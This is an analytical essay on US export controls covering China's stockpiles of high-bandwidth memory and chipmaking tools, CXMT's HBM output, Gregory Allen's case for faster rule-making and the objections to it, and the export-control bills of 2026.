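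The old stockpile still matters a lot to Huawei in 2026. A 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, and either version of the Ascend 950 has about half. The 910Cs therefore make up 29% of Huawei's expected chips but almost 40% of their computing power. Even if all 13 million stacks had gone into working 910Cs, though, the chips would have matched only about three weeks of Nvidia's 2026 output.

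Epoch AI models the old stockpile as running out during 2026, about two years after the rule was published. Wang had predicted in December 2024 that Chinese companies would not feel the effects until late 2025 or 2026 because they had prepared. Recent reporting suggests this was about right. In Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), people familiar with the matter described an intense shortage of HBM in China and said buyers were paying several times the usual price through unofficial channels. Huawei and three Chinese rivals had raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

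The price rises are weaker evidence than the shortage itself, since memory was scarce worldwide in 2026. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) describe this scarcity in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* and doubt that the three big HBM makers would risk breaking the controls when they could sell all their output elsewhere. The stockpile was also mostly HBM2E, which does not suit Huawei's 950DT. Huawei could therefore run short of the memory it needs for new chips before it uses up the old stacks.

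### CXMT's purchases and its absence from the Entity List

The shortage would end if China could make enough HBM of its own. CXMT had reportedly been buying tools to make HBM since February 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT expected to be put on the Entity List and stockpiled several years' worth of tools that year.

The bureau never added CXMT to the Entity List. The December 2024 rule restricted some of the tools that make the vertical connections through a stack, and the bureau added 140 other organisations to the list. One was XMC, a smaller Chinese company also developing HBM, although it received a special licence exemption. Because CXMT was not listed, it could still buy many tools that had other uses, and it would keep the machines it already owned under any new rule.

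Allen attributes the omission to toolmakers' reluctance to lose sales to CXMT, which grew from a reported 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. CSIS also cites an unconfirmed DIGITIMES report that the Japanese government argued strongly against listing CXMT. If Japan was willing to keep licensing sales to CXMT, the company could still have bought Japanese tools after a US listing.

CXMT's tools have so far produced little advanced HBM. By the end of 2024 CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2, a generation behind the HBM2E in Huawei's stockpile. By the end of 2025 it was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, who expect nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. They estimate that only about a quarter of its HBM3 output is usable, because roughly 35% of the memory chips pass inspection and about 70% of those then survive stacking and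 packaging.

CXMT has also been slow to start because ordinary memory currently earns it higher margins than HBM, and a wafer yields more than three times as much ordinary memory. The prospectus for its stock-market listing includes no dedicated HBM project. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect state pressure to push its HBM capacity up to 100,000 wafers a month in 2028. The tools it bought early could therefore matter more in the next few years than they have so far.

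In late October 2026 Reuters reported that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a newer generation, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese designers of AI chips could not get enough memory elsewhere.

CXMT was still not on the Entity List in September 2025, nine months after the rule. The Pentagon added it to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, but that list does not govern exports, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). In November 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the Commerce Department to deny CXMT access to American technology, according to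 Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). On the same day, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026) described growing criticism in Congress of the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

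## Gregory Allen's argument about timing, and the objections to it

Allen blames both stockpiles on the US government taking longer to write controls than Chinese companies take to stock up. He wants simple rules, issued quickly and revised often. That would have stopped many of the sales described above, but not the ones that the rules allowed, and acting faster also has drawbacks.

### The argument and the remedy

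In his December 2024 paper for CSIS, Allen observes that the United States and its allies had managed to update their chip controls only about once a year. US officials had been promising annual updates since 2022, so buyers could plan for them. Details also leaked, as they did with HBM. Chinese companies then acted within weeks and were willing to make large, risky purchases. Their stockpiles reduced the immediate harm of the new rule to them and their American suppliers. But Allen argues that the stockpiles also made it easier for China to become self-sufficient, which he considers the greatest long-term threat, and harder for foreign users of the same chips and tools to compete.

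In April 2025, Allen gave a House subcommittee his explanation for the delays. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*, he described officials who argue over whether to launch a surprise attack or no attack, then settle on "attack without the surprise", which he called the worst of the choices.

One of Allen's examples was Nvidia's H800, a slightly weaker version of its H100 AI chip. Nvidia quickly designed the H800 after the October 2022 rule barred it from selling the H100 to China, and it could sell the new chip there legally until Washington restricted it in October 2023. Chinese companies bought large numbers in the meantime. The October 2022 rule had come with almost no warning, so the delay was in correcting the rule.

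Allen therefore thinks a simple rule that comes quickly usually works better than an elaborate one that comes too late, and that waiting for more consultation is itself a policy choice. But frequent revision gives buyers a constant reason to keep a reserve. It also takes staff, and Allen told the subcommittee that the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget had fallen, adjusted for inflation, since the controls began.

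Allen's two papers differ on how the tool purchases affected Chinese toolmakers. The November 2024 paper for CSIS notes that growth in their revenue and research spending had slowed, and suggests that the surge of imports may have temporarily reduced growth in demand for their machines. It also suggests that the 2022 and 2023 rules contributed by cutting them off from foreign help. The December paper argues that stockpiling made it easier for China to become self-sufficient.

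Both can be true, because making chips and making tools are different industries. A chipmaker with a stockpile of Dutch and Japanese machines has less immediate reason to try Chinese ones. But it can keep making chips and gaining experience, and it needs Chinese suppliers to replace fewer kinds of machine. Allen makes this point about CXMT, and adds that Chinese firms are no doubt trying to copy the foreign equipment they own. If he is right, the stockpile hurt Chinese toolmakers at first and may help them later.

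### Sales that an earlier rule would not have stopped

SMIC could keep buying many American tools after the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020. The bureau presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" at 10 nanometres and below, and judged everything else case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures from two toolmakers on their applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates from January 2021:

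| | Toolmaker A, to December 2024 | Toolmaker B, to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

The bureau approved five out of six of the first toolmaker's applications on which it reached a decision. The data do not show what the licences covered, and the committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced. Still, the listing was already in force when the bureau approved these sales, so only a stricter licensing policy could have stopped them.

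The pending applications are the best evidence of slow licensing, although the committee does not report how long they had been waiting. Slow licensing has the opposite effect from slow rule-making, because a seller that needs a licence cannot ship until it gets one.

The bureau's advisory opinions are harder to assess because it rarely publishes them. These are letters in which the bureau tells a company how the rules apply to a particular case, such as whether a certain fab makes advanced chips. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy help set the rules, but the bureau generally decides the opinions alone. Industry sources told CSIS that the opinions had greatly expanded the range of tools companies could legally sell to China. The claim is plausible, but CSIS gives no count and names no fab, so the size of the effect can't be estimated.

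Lam Research's sales are better evidence for acting quickly. Companies that were already on a US restricted list when they bought made up 29% of Lam's revenue from China in 2023 and 7% in 2024. The share from all companies on a list by February 2025 rose from 39% in 2023 to 59% in 2024. The share from companies that were listed only after they bought therefore rose from about 10% to about 52%.

The committee suspects that Lam moved sales to companies that had taken the place of restricted ones. It does not allege that Lam broke the law, and some of these buyers were equipping their own fabs. But listing the buyers earlier could have stopped many of the sales, or at least required Lam to apply for licences. In October 2024, the committee's leaders wrote to the Commerce Department about SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three of the toolmakers' major customers. The bureau listed them two months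 later.

An exception in the rule weakened the controls on the memory maker XMC, a subsidiary of YMTC, which Washington listed in December 2022. YMTC was among the companies that kept buying American equipment through shell companies, and CSIS calls XMC arguably the most important example. When the bureau listed XMC in December 2024, it warned of a significant risk that the company would become involved in advanced chips. But it made XMC eligible for a new licence exception, Restricted Fabrication Facility, which lets suppliers ship many less sensitive tools without applying for a licence.

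Suppliers may not use the exception for tools they know will make advanced chips. Allen doubts that this limit would stop XMC from buying tools for older chips and later using them to make HBM. The listing was still stricter than the earlier rules, which had left XMC off the Entity List. Listing XMC a year sooner would have blocked some tools, but not those the exception allows.

### When warning time matters most

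Advance warning of export controls helps a buyer most when the good can be stored, a seller is willing and able to deliver it, and the buyer can pay early. HBM met all three conditions in late 2024. The stacks are small, Samsung had memory that Western chip designers did not want, and Huawei could afford far more than it needed that year. Chipmaking tools are bulkier and take longer to deliver, but state-owned buyers could pay for them in advance, and ASML had machines to spare in 2023 because other customers had postponed deliveries.

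China's attempt to buy an EUV machine failed on the second condition. Allen (2025) writes in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that SMIC reportedly ordered one in April 2018. In July 2019, before SMIC had received the machine, the Dutch government cancelled the export licence at Washington's urging. Ordering more than a year ahead did not help SMIC because the sale already needed a licence that the government could withdraw.

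Maintenance is difficult to stockpile. A fab can store spare parts and train its own technicians, but it cannot have ASML's engineers do several years of servicing in advance. Advance warning would therefore weaken a servicing ban less than it would weaken a ban on memory.

### Objections to acting faster

Tool controls are slow partly because three governments have to agree on them. At the April 2025 hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that American controls achieve little if foreign companies can sell China the equivalent. Allen accepted much of this. He called negotiation with allies time-consuming, but warned that using the foreign direct product rule against them would be a heavy imposition and could lead them to develop substitutes for American parts.

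Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less worried about substitutes. He points out in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that every tool contains chips, so a foreign toolmaker would have to remove American technology from the whole chip supply chain, which he says only China is trying to do. This is a good reason to think that allied firms could not escape American jurisdiction soon, but their governments might still not cooperate. In November 2026 Dutch members of parliament urged their government to resist an American bill on ASML's sales, and some called for European protective measures, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

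None of this explains the delay on HBM, which Washington could restrict without waiting for Seoul.

A second objection is that stockpiles do not last. This is a fair point about HBM, where a late rule only gives China extra chips and its memory makers more time. Tools last much longer, but they need parts and repairs, and McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

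China can still get that help. American rules bar US citizens and companies from servicing equipment at China's advanced fabs, but Dutch and Japanese firms keep staff on site, including at SMIC and Huawei facilities. Restricting their work would reduce the value of machines China already owns, so governments could still recover some of what they lost by acting late on tools, but not what they lost on HBM.

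Toolmakers also argue that sales to China pay for research that keeps them ahead. Allen replies that China would use American machines to build up its own toolmakers no matter how many it bought. He compares the argument to selling China nuclear submarines to fund better American ones. The comparison illustrates his point about China's intentions but does not show how much research would be lost without the sales.

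The toolmakers' statements are more useful. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts worldwide demand for wafers, and that it does not matter where they are made. ASML's previous chief executive and the head of KLA have said much the same. If they are right, fabs outside China would eventually buy most of the tools that Chinese fabs could not. The switch would be harder for tools used at older nodes, where CSIS reports that many foreign chipmakers are wary of investing because they fear Chinese overcapacity. A sudden ban would also give toolmakers less time to find other buyers than one they saw coming, so it would cost them more at first.

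The last objection is that controls push China to develop its own tools. According to Zhang, Dassen said in October 2026 that further restrictions would do this. Allen answers that China's plans are older than the controls. An official roadmap from 2015 called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China has also come to dominate solar cells and the equipment that makes them, although the United States never restricted that equipment.

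This shows that dropping the controls would not end China's effort. But Allen accepts that they made Chinese companies and officials more determined, starting with the American ban on chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The following year YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to removing American technology from its production, although no significant US control yet applied to it. The threat of a control can be enough to make companies look for substitutes. If the control comes long after the first signs of it, they can start looking while they can still buy foreign tools. This supports Allen's view that half measures have most of the drawbacks of controls and few of the benefits.

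### Broader controls or closer alignment with allies

The select committee and McGuire care more about what the rules cover than how fast they appear. Both want country-wide controls on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for all advanced chips, and on all DUV lithography machines. They would apply American rules to Dutch and Japanese tools if those governments did not adopt matching ones. McGuire would do this by first suspending the allies' exemptions, then restoring them for countries that match the American rules, as Washington did with its controls on Russia in 2022.

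Their approach would also solve some of the timing problems. A country-wide rule needs no list of buyers, so a new company could not buy in place of a restricted one before the bureau listed it. The rule is also simple, as Allen recommends. But it would cost far more, because most fabs at 90 nanometres and below use the same wafers, and McGuire intends the ban to slow China's production of ordinary chips as well.

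Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, puts more weight on the costs to American companies, but he does not defend the existing rules. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told the same House hearing as McGuire that American firms lose sales while similar Japanese tools still reach China. He would try diplomacy first and use the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy did not work soon. He left Congress to decide whether to restrict production of older chips.

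Ball and McGuire agree that allied controls should match American ones and that Washington should be ready to impose them. They differ on how long to negotiate and how many older tools to cover. Ball objects mainly to the mismatch between American and allied rules, which would get worse if Washington alone moved faster.

### The export-control bills of 2026

Congress took up several of these ideas in April 2026. The MATCH Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced on 2 April, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If they did not, the bureau would have to extend US jurisdiction to their tools. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the first version also contained new country-wide restrictions, but that Baumgartner offered a narrower one after toolmakers objected.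 The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

Two other bills on the committee's agenda that day dealt more directly with speed. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supported both, describes them in its *Action Alert* (2026). One would make the officials who manage the Entity List vote within 30 days on proposals to change it. The other would let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy propose new controls and get a vote within 30 days. A third bill might slow the bureau down, because it would require other agencies to review "is informed" letters, which the bureau can use to tell individual companies that they need a licence without first publishing a rule.

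By July, lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing had objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the measures as the MATCH Act, a bill on sales of advanced AI chips and a bill on tracking those chips. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December, but the defence bill had not yet become law. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing a ban.

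Neither of the bills with 30-day votes is among the three. The package would broaden the controls but would not speed up the next rule, and the MATCH Act would itself give a long warning. If it became law at the end of December and the 150 days started then, allies would have until late May 2027, almost fourteen months after Baumgartner introduced it. By comparison, Chinese buyers had about five months between the first report of the HBM rule and the compliance deadline.

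Chinese firms may already be using the time to stockpile. In October 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* reported that they were buying chipmaking machines in bulk before they lost access, and were aiming for three years' supply. The report mentions growing American pressure but does not tie the purchases to the MATCH Act. Chinese fabs were also expanding and had expected tighter rules for years, so some of this buying would probably have happened without the bill.
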